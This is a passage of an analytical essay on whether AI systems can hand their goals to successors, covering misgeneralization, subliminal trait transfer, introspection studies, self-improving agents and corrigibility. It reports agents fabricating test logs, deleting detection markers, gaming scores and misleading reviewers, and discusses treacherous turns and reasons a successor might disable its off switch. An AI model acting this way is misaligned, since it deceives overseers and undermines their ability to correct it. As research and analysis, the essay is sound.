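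Salib's main argument, which does not depend on self-reference, is that a trained AI may not hold the objective that its training rewarded. AI1 and AI2 could therefore have different goals even if they shared a single objective function, stored in one place and producing one score, or if AI1 became AI2 by training itself further. AI1 earned its rewards by bending metal into clips, and it may have come to value bending for its own sake. AI2, trained on the same objective, may discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. AI2 would then be an improvement according to the objective function but a failure by AI1's own values.

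AI1 can read and copy the objective function, but its learned goal is spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody knows how to read. AI1 could transfer the goal without reading it by copying all its parameters. But an exact copy would be no more capable than the original, and further training could change the copy's goal.

Researchers have produced goal misgeneralization in small systems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a failure in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one rewarded in training. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it had to dodge obstacles and reach a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

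Another of their agents needed keys to open chests, and received a reward only for opening the chests. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

A wrong goal can also be hard to detect from an agent's score. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a baseline agent picked up the coin 55.5% of the time. The standard trained agent did so only 3.63 percentage points more often, possibly because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

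### Describing a goal that nobody has written down

People who train an AI face goal misgeneralization too, but they also lack a correct objective to train on. Demski and Garrabrant describe the first problem of value loading as "We don't know what we want." Salib's example is an AI told to clean all the dust from one room, which might take apart everything in the room to avoid missing a speck. If its designers added an instruction to protect the furniture, it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking its work.

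Small errors in the description of the goals matter more as the successor becomes more capable. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. Height is a fair guide to basketball ability, but a coach who picked players by height alone would get worse players than the usual relationship between height and ability predicts. Some measures work well under a weak search but fail badly when a stronger search reaches unusual options. A description that was good enough for one AI may therefore not be good enough for its successor.

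Designers could limit how hard the AI searches. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the quantilizer, an agent that starts with a set of actions that people trust on average and picks at random from, say, the best 1%. The expected error is then at most 100 times the average error in the whole set, however the errors are distributed. But a quantilizer has no special reason to keep this limit when it improves itself or builds another agent. Omohundro argues that an AI has a reason to preserve its utility function, but the limit is not part of that function.

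Another approach is to direct the AI to the people whose values matter, without describing those values. In the simplest version, people press a button to reward the AI when they like what it has done. A capable AI could get more reward by seizing the button. Demski and Garrabrant prefer a design in which the AI predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it using the present reward process. A plan to seize the button would score badly. The realistic chess player rejects its bug for a similar reason.

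Someone still has to specify the standard, and an AI that correctly locates value in people may find it easier to change what people want than to provide it. For example, it could give them a drug that made them want nothing but the drug, and their wishes would then be very easy to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant compare the AI to someone trying to help a toddler, who will seem to want almost anything if the questions are framed the right way. They want what they call a stable pointer to value, which would refer to what people want without giving the AI a reason to tamper with it.

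The discussion so far assumes that there is one set of wishes to find, but human delegation usually involves developers, users and many other people, who disagree. Even if each of them could write down a complete ranking of outcomes, the group might not have one. Suppose that three people rank three policies as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences are circular even though each member's are consistent. In his talk, Omohundro described a single agent with circular preferences that travels from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back to Memphis, approving of every move and using up its resources.

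Designers therefore have to decide how to combine people's wishes, and people will disagree about that as well. Anthropic's constitution avoids this circularity and gives Claude a definite target because one company chose its contents, but the target is then that company's description rather than a goal everyone already shared.

People also change their values when they learn more or think for longer, and they often regard the change as an improvement. Someone who comes to care about an animal's suffering after learning that it can feel pain would not want an AI to hold them to their earlier view, but a realistic agent that began with that view would do so. Designers could instead give the AI a fixed goal of satisfying people's considered values and let it update its estimate of what those are, so that it could keep learning without changing its utility function. But the designers would have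 to say which changes count as reflection and which as manipulation, and the drug example shows how important that distinction is.

AIs could face these problems too. Salib's AI1 might never discover that it cares about bending, and an AI building a successor on people's behalf would take on their disagreements. But an AI with its own goal at least has only itself to satisfy.

### Whether simple goals are easier to pass on

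Some of Salib's critics replied that the problem is harder for some AIs than for others. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips should find it easier to give a successor the same goal, because the goal is simple. An AI that shared human values would have much more to get right and would have to be more cautious. If so, the AIs that could build successors most confidently would be those whose goals people like least.

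The argument is sound for an AI with an explicit utility function that it can copy in a few lines. It is weaker for trained systems, because the intended goals in Langosco and colleagues' misgeneralization experiments were already very simple, such as reaching a coin, finding some cheese or opening chests. They suggest that training tends to produce a substitute goal when the substitute is easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because it uses simpler features or brings more frequent rewards. In the coin experiment, "go right" is simpler than "get the coin". Whether an AI learns the intended goal therefore depends on how easy that goal is to learn compared with others that would earn the same reward in training.

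Sometimes an agent's preference is hard to predict from the goal it was trained on. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Shape and colour had fitted the reward equally well in training, and the agent happened to follow colour.

Such mistakes are easier to repair when the goal is simple. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. The maze agent needed more variation. It was trained to find cheese in the upper right corner, and it kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. In both cases,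 the researchers knew exactly which goal they wanted, so they could see what to vary.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, developed this remedy into a theory. Ordinary training looks for high average reward. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that training stops once the agent's average is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the intended goal and its substitute come apart in no more than 2% of training levels, an agent that fails completely in those levels loses at most 0.02 on average. It can pass with the wrong goal. (It need not have the wrong goal, and in the CoinRun experiments 2% was enough to help a great deal.)

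Their alternative is to train the agent against an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. An agent that ignores the coin will then meet many levels where doing so loses it reward. They proved that an agent trained almost perfectly in this way does almost as well as possible on the intended goal under any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments with simple grid worlds, existing methods of this kind resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training, though not in every case.

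The proof assumes that the builder can train the agent in the levels where the goals diverge, and that it has a reliable reward for the intended goal there. Such a reward is easier to specify for a simple goal. An AI that knows it wants paperclips can score any strange situation by counting them. People have no such measure when a proxy diverges from their real values, because they are often unsure or disagree in those situations. But AI1 has this advantage only if it knows its own goal. If it cares about bending and rewards AI2 for clips, even perfect training will give it a successor with the wrong goal.

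The critics are therefore right that some goals are easier to pass on, but this is because the builder can reliably recognise success, which a short description of the goal does not guarantee. An AI with an explicit goal in its code can keep or translate that goal exactly, which people cannot do, so for such an AI the contrast between shared and foreign values is close to a difference in kind. For trained systems the difference is one of degree and depends on how much of the old system the builder keeps. Editing a few weights leaves most of what produced the old goal in place. Further training puts more of it at risk, whether the system is the original or a copy. Training a new network from scratch carries over only the objective, so an AI that builds its successor this way is in a position more like that of its human makers than that of an AI that edits itself.

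## Inspecting and testing a trained successor

Demski and Garrabrant assume that the initial agent "gets to decide exactly what the successor agent looks like". This is true of a programmer who writes the successor's code, but only partly true of someone who trains a neural network. The builder of a network chooses its architecture, its training data and what to reward, but a training algorithm sets its billions of weights, making small adjustments until the network scores well. Nobody picks the final values or knows what most of them do.

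The builder can still read and change every weight. But weights aren't labeled the way the columns of a bank's database are, so the builder can't look up the network's goal or type in a different one. The builder also can't infer the goal from the training reward, because the network may have learned a different goal that earned the same reward (goal misgeneralization).

An AI that trains its successor has the same files as a human developer and the same difficulty reading the successor's goal from them. It can't read its own goal either, so it has nothing exact to compare the successor's goal with. Proofs from source code help little here, so human and AI builders both have to rely on experiments. They are worse off than Demski and Garrabrant's initial agent, because they don't fully decide what the successor will be.

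People who expect AIs to manage better than humans point out that an AI can experiment on copies of itself and may know its own mind better than people know theirs. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay arguing against near-certain predictions of AI takeover, adds that an AI may find another AI's mind easier to interpret than a human would, because the two AIs might "think" in the same language.

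### Copies of the builder

Copying gives an AI little advantage over its developers in studying the successor. An AI that can access its own weights can experiment on copies, as Fan and colleagues' model did when it tested its edits on a clone, but a company that holds the weights can make the same copies and run the same experiments.

The ability to copy itself gives an AI a larger advantage in judging its successor by its own standards. To find out whether it approves of 100,000 things the successor has done, an AI can run 1,000 copies of itself and have each one look at 100, and every copy will apply the AI's own values. A company can't copy the people whose wishes the successor is meant to serve, so it has to hire people who disagree with one another and with the company, or train a model to imitate them.

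The copies can check more answers than the original could alone, but they bring no new point of view. If the original can't recognise a certain kind of manipulative answer, all 1,000 copies will probably approve it.

### What models can report about themselves

A model's description of its own mind is weak evidence by itself. Its training text contains many people describing their thoughts, so it can produce a convincing report without any access to what is happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem by inserting something into a model and checking whether the model detected it.

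Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it read a request to talk about a given word. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern that roughly represented the concept. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations in a different conversation, in which the model was told that researchers might inject thoughts and was asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought and name the concept. It had to report the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it might have worked out the answer from its own output.

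With 50 concepts and the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported an injected thought. The injections did not increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it agreeable. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection.

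Later experiments suggest that figures like those for Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, understate what models can detect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied that anything had happened, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, which faded in the last layers. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It was still poor at naming the concept. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had used, compared with about 3.17 bits for perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts.

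*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports similar results for Gemma3-27B, an open model, on 500 concepts. Training models to refuse some requests seems also to teach them to deny having inner states. When the researchers removed the direction in the model's activations associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The model detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

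They also used saved versions of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, to look for the stage of training that produces this ability. The base model and the version trained to imitate good answers often claimed to detect a thought when there was none. The ability to tell whether a thought was present appeared only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

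So models do have some access to their own states, but these experiments test something much easier than identifying one's own goals. The researchers insert a strong concept into a particular conversation, and the model has to notice that it doesn't belong there. A goal that shapes everything a model does would not stand out in this way. Earlier studies that Lindsey cites are more relevant to goals. They found that models can to some extent predict their own behaviour and identify tendencies they acquired in training. An AI that builds a successor might therefore have a rough idea of its own goals.

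The builder's developers could get much of the same information by asking it, and they can check its answers with injections, as these researchers did. The builder's self-knowledge also covers only the builder. To learn about the successor in the same way, the builder would have to ask the successor, and would then depend on the honesty of the system it was testing.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

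There is better evidence that related models share a "language", though neither model can read it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data unrelated to the trait. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, through an instruction or extra training. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers, delete any output that contains anything else, and train a student model on what remains. If the student and teacher started as copies of the same model, the student often comes to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour can pass to the student in the same way.

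*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with new traits. One student, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump. It mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. A classifier trained to tell a trait-carrying teacher's sequences from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, so an inspector using it would have found almost no sign of the trait in the training data.

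This can happen because the teacher and student start from the same weights. A small change to the teacher's weights that makes it prefer owls also slightly changes which numbers it produces. The student can most easily imitate those numbers by changing its weights in a similar way, which also makes it prefer owls. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts from the teacher's initial weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move it further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the activations. Removing that direction from the student eliminated nearly all of the effect.

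An AI that wrote the training data for a successor could therefore pass on goals that it had never stated and couldn't read. This would help the AI if it wanted its successor to resemble it. It would be a risk for people who had asked the AI to train a successor with better goals, because checking the data for signs of the old goals might not reveal them. Human delegation has no close counterpart to this, because a human who writes training data does not share initial weights with the model.

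The channel is unreliable, though. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, and their Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers generated by teachers that favored those animals. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the teacher's trait can miss it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases in ordinary language instead of numbers and found strong transmission for only two of five traits.

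In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect with LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small set of additions to them. The effect first grew and then shrank as they increased the size of these additions, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

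So a builder that trained all of its successor's weights might pass on little in this way, and probably even less if it started from a newly trained base model, as developers often do for a large gain in capability. The shared "language" is most useful for small changes to an existing system.

### Earlier versions watching later ones

A builder that can't read its successor's goal can still watch what the successor does. In his post on Arbital, Christiano argued that such ordinary empirical methods could give fairly high confidence. Previous versions of a system would watch their successors work and check that each change worked as intended. Developers would also deploy new systems in a way that made deception hard to hide. He noted that a system has to calculate when deceiving its overseers would benefit it, and that an overseer might be able to monitor that calculation.

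He expected tens of important changes at most, because ten gains of 30% make a system more than 13 times as efficient. He also estimated that developers could hold changes back and apply them in batches, each worth a 30% gain, while slowing progress by less than 25%. A simple model is consistent with this estimate. If the speed of research is proportional to the system's efficiency, a 30% gain takes 0.26 units of time with continuous upgrading and 0.30 with a single batch, so batching slows progress by about an eighth. Smaller gains are also easier to check, because the old system can still follow the new one's arguments and judge its finished work.

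Christiano worried most about errors that would leave a system behaving almost exactly as intended but change what it was trying to achieve and give it a reason to hide the change. He thought that designers could avoid such a specific bug more easily than bugs in general. This is plausible for hand-written programs, where someone would have to make that particular mistake, but less reassuring for a trained network, where the builder never wrote the goal and many different goals can produce good behaviour in training.

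Demski and Garrabrant discuss the same danger using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well during training because it plans to take control after deployment. They add that a builder won't see this in weak systems, since such a plan only makes sense for a capable one. Earlier versions might therefore pass every test without deception, leaving the builder with no warning about a later one.

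### How reliable a chain of handovers has to be

If each upgrade might lose the goal, even a short series of upgrades requires high reliability. Suppose each upgrade preserves the goal with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and no later version recovers a lost goal. The goal then has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten upgrades. To raise that chance to 95%, each upgrade would have to preserve the goal about 99.5% of the time.

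Independence is a strong assumption, and Christiano rejected it for software. He pointed out that a large change is not overwhelmingly likely to fail just because it consists of many small ones, since related changes tend to fail together. Suppose the only risk is a 5% chance that the method of training successors has a basic flaw, which would ruin every handover. The goal then survives all ten handovers with probability 0.95, the same as for one.

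A mixture is more realistic. If the chance of a shared flaw is 4% and separate accidents at each handover account for the rest of the 5% chance of failure, each handover taken alone still succeeds 95% of the time, but the chance that all ten succeed is 0.96 × (0.95/0.96)¹⁰, or about 86%.

| Source of the 5% risk at each handover | Chance that the goal survives ten |
|---|---|
| Separate accidents only | 60% |
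| Mostly a shared flaw, with some separate accidents | 86% |
| A shared flaw only | 95% |

But correlation also makes the checks worse. Suppose three monitors each miss one bad successor in ten. All three will miss the same one only once in a thousand cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they share the same blind spot. Christiano thought a new situation was unlikely to break several different supervisory systems at once, but that assumes the systems fail independently. Earlier versions of one AI are unlikely to do so because they have a common base and similar training. They would be more useful alongside monitors that people or other developers had built differently.

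*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a more hopeful version of the chain. No AI in it has to control one vastly smarter than itself, because each builds a successor only slightly more capable. The effort available for oversight also grows as the AIs improve. Later versions might even be better than earlier ones, because an AI that reliably followed instructions on year-long research tasks could build one that followed them on longer tasks and in other fields. Each handover could then repair the goal as well as lose it, so the calculation above would be too pessimistic.

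A commenter on the essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* objected that this takes the hard part for granted, which is telling whether an AI doing alignment research is making the next system more obedient or merely better at escaping oversight. The essay's author replied that this needs checking only for the first such AI, because a trustworthy AI would check the next, and that the first need not be much smarter than people. But an AI that has drifted from the goal has no reason of its own to return to it, so correcting it depends on the drift being partial or on somebody else noticing.

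Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, measured how a trait passed down a real chain of models, though nobody was trying to preserve the trait. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it produce number sequences. A fresh copy of the original model was trained only on those numbers, then produced numbers to train the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. Averaged over three chains, the rate was 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

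The researchers also measured the trait inside the models. Training had moved the teachers' activations in a particular direction, and the researchers compared how far each student's activations had moved in that direction. By this measure, the tenth generation kept about 57% of the trait. That is close to the 60% in the calculation, but the share lost at each step was not constant. It was largest at the first step and kept shrinking after that. If the trend continued, about 45% would remain after a hundred generations, whereas keeping a constant 95% per step would leave 0.6%. The results come from three selected chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. The figures measure the strength of a trait, not the probability that a goal survives intact.

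The experiment also shows that a behavioural test can miss a trait the model still has. When the researchers removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation students did not mention owls in any of 180 answers, yet the internal measure stayed positive on every question. They then took the difference between a tenth-generation student's activations and the original model's, and added it to the original model. With no system prompt, the original model began to mention owls, in 18.9% of answers across the three chains.

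Vo and colleagues needed the first models in the chains to build their internal measure, and they had to know which trait to look for. A builder worried about an unknown goal in its successor has neither those models nor that knowledge. A model's answers also don't reveal what it will pass on. The researchers trained eight teachers that differed only in the random choices made during training. All eight mentioned owls every time, but the share of each teacher's number sequences that was clean enough to use ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%.

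### Scores in place of proofs

Several systems already select their own successors by testing them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system scores each new version on programming problems, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite would help.

The system keeps an archive of agents it has produced. In each round it picks some as parents, and each parent modifies itself to create a new agent. An agent that isn't currently the best can still have valuable descendants, which the system would lose if it kept only the top scorer. The agents can edit their own tools and working methods, but not the procedure that manages the archive and selects the parents.

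In one experiment, agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they had not, and invented logs to match. The researchers set the system to work on this problem and wrote a function that used special markers in the logs to detect false claims. One version of the agent scored well by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, so the function could no longer detect the false claims. The fixed outer procedure did not prevent this, because the markers were in code that the agent could edit. A test of this kind is safe only if the system under test can't access anything the test relies on.

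Later systems give the agents more control or change what the score measures. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 design that also lets agents edit the procedure for improving themselves. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its whole branch of descendants. This score is closer to what a builder wants to know about a successor that will build further successors, but it still measures only what the tests cover.

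*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether AIs can improve another system's goals by testing. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and obeying hidden instructions in documents. Five agents worked on a problem at once for up to 48 hours. They could read one another's results, but they could not imitate a stronger model or see the test questions. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

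The best methods closed 26% of the gap to a perfect score for sycophancy and 96% for exploiting flaws in a reward, with the other problems in between. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea, but only the agents could revise theirs after seeing results, so the comparison favours the agents.

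Choosing the best of many attempts also overstates how good the chosen one is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had random error with a standard deviation of three points, the best would look about eight points better than it was. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, an agent exploited this noise by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score. In other cases, agents imitated the format of the benchmarks or tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve their methods. The 39 cases were 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, but this excludes any cheating that the monitors missed.

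The check for damage to the models' other abilities was also weak. It rejected a method only if the drop in score was too large to be due to chance, which with a few hundred questions meant roughly 11 to 13 points. According to the appendix to Chen and colleagues' study, the winning methods lowered the models' scores for following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them, and still passed.

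In these experiments the builder was far more capable than the model it worked on. Chen and colleagues also ran one test with a weaker builder, which is the case that matters for successor-building. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not invent new training methods. The researchers measured progress with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the response.

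In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. A weaker model can therefore make a somewhat stronger one behave better, at least where it has a good measure of behaviour. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise this score, which covers only the ten chosen problems, whereas Anthropic's training has many other purposes. The two models were also close in capability, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

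People had chosen the ten problems and supplied ways to measure them. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark for an agent to optimise against, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Other failures might appear only in work that lasts for days, where each test is slow and expensive, so progress on alignment would fall behind progress on capabilities.

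### Judging research that has no score

A builder without a benchmark has to decide which problems are worth investigating and which methods might work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of this ability by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to research questions. Experienced researchers rated the proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings.

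The researchers often disagreed with each other. Before discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's an estimated 53% of the time, barely above chance. The estimate rose to 68% for preferences that people held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

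The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Almost every model scored within two standard deviations of chance, including some of the best at general agentic work. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one addressed it.

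Human judgment is the standard in this test because no better one is available, and an AI could disagree with it and be right. The low scores still matter for human delegation, because people who hand alignment research to AIs need some way to tell better judgments from worse ones. An AI working towards its own goals would not need to match human preferences, but it would still have to choose among research plans without a score. TASTE gives little reason to think the models that do best on measurable problems are already good at making such choices.

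## What the builder can still correct after handing over

Even a builder that tests its successor carefully may discover a serious fault only after the successor has started work. The options for correcting it then depend on whether anyone who holds the original goals is still around and whether the successor will accept correction.

### Who is left to object

When an AI improves itself, the changed version takes over the old version's hardware, memory and unfinished tasks. If the change has altered its goals, nothing with the old goals remains to object. Some readers of Salib's argument suggested that an AI could avoid this by changing itself in small steps, keeping backups and undoing any step that went wrong. He replied that an AI whose goals had shifted would not want to go back, because it would want to preserve its new goals. The tendency to preserve goals, which Omohundro predicted,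 would then protect the wrong ones. Salib allowed that an AI might predict such a shift and stop just in time, but he doubted it could do so unless it had already learned to read its own goals.

An AI that builds a separate successor may survive to notice its mistake, but it would be weaker than the successor. In Salib's example, AI1 would try to stop AI2 from casting metal instead of bending it, and might try to destroy AI2. AI2 can foresee this, so it has good reason to destroy AI1 first. Still, survival is useful to AI1 mainly as insurance against such a mistake. Salib notes that AI1 might gladly let AI2 replace it if AI2 were perfectly aligned with AI1's highest priorities.

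People who build an AI also survive the handover, and they begin with far more power over the result. They can shut the system down, retrain it or put an older model back into service. They also have courts and regulators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes new AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but thinks liability can't ensure safety by itself. A lawsuit works by putting pressure on the company, so it can get a model corrected only while the company still controls that model.

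### Why humans want corrigibility and some AIs would not

All of these measures work better if the successor cooperates. In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. A corrigible AI lets people shut it down or change its goals, does not deceive them to prevent either, and passes this disposition on to any system it builds.

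*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an attempt to add a term to an AI's utility function that would make it accept shutdown without affecting the rest of its behaviour. According to the paper, the best result was an AI that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Indifference is a weak safeguard, because any small advantage in disabling the switch would lead the AI to disable it.

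Humans want corrigibility because they don't know whether their successor has the goals they intended. An AI that was sure its successor shared its goals would need it much less. If the successor also had better judgement, the first AI would usually make things worse by overruling it. A corrigible successor might also accept correction from somebody else, such as a person who wanted to change the goals both AIs shared.

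Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that shared goals don't guarantee good decisions. An AI might know exactly what a person wants but choose a disastrous action because it lacks a fact that the person knows. If an initial agent had a successor with the same goals, it could tell the successor the missing fact, and the successor would want to take it into account. The initial agent would therefore need only a way to send messages. Humans also need the power to override a successor, because it might not share their goals and so might ignore what they tell it.

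### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which an AI would have a positive reason to keep its off switch working. In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing human oversight; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this uncertainty as an opening move in which Nature picks the action's value and only the human learns it.

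Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and probability 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, the human lets the action go ahead if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Deferring then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot's expected gain from leaving the switch alone is 4.

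Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. The good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e, which contributes 6 − 6e, and the bad action goes ahead with probability e, which subtracts 4e. Deferring is therefore worth 6 − 10e. When e reaches 0.4, this falls to 2, the same as acting at once, so deferring no longer has an advantage.

This break-even point equals the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that leans towards acting should defer as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. The human therefore has to be more and more reliable as the robot becomes more confident:

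| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version for a human who makes no mistakes. The robot never loses by deferring, and it gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing, and it should defer only if the human makes no mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

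In the model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of the formula, a person misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 12% of the time, but an action worth +1 or −1 about 45% of the time. A robot that is 60% confident an action is good would then defer to the person on the important action and go ahead with the trivial one. This is reassuring if people's mistakes follow that pattern, but a highly capable successor's most important actions may also be the ones people understand least.

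Designers can't solve this by making the robot extremely unsure of what people want. Such a robot would defer readily but be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

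The game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human, and training may not produce such a robot. The CoinRun agent that learned to run right is not unsure about what people want, because its goal doesn't refer to them. For this agent, being switched off by a person is like a random power failure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent in that position gains nothing by deferring. If an action is worth 2 to the agent and a person would block it half the time regardless of its value, waiting for the person's decision is worth only 1.

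### An earlier version as the overseer

The argument for deferring also changes if the overseer is an earlier version of the successor. The human in the game knows her own preferences, and the robot can't work them out by thinking harder. An earlier version may have the same goals as the successor but know fewer facts. If the successor knows everything the earlier version knows, the earlier version's decision gives the successor no new information.

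Suppose both versions think the action has a 60% chance of being good. The earlier version approves it, so deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once. The successor then finds evidence that reduces the chance to 30%, so by its estimate acting is now worth −4 and switching off is worth 0. The earlier version hasn't seen the evidence and still approves, so the successor would expect to lose 4 by deferring. The successor could explain the evidence first, but then the earlier version would only reach the conclusion the successor had already reached.

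A successor that trusts its own goals therefore has little reason to obey its earlier self. It has a better reason if it suspects its goals have drifted but still wants to act on the original ones, because the earlier version is an authority on those goals, much as a person is an authority on what she wants.

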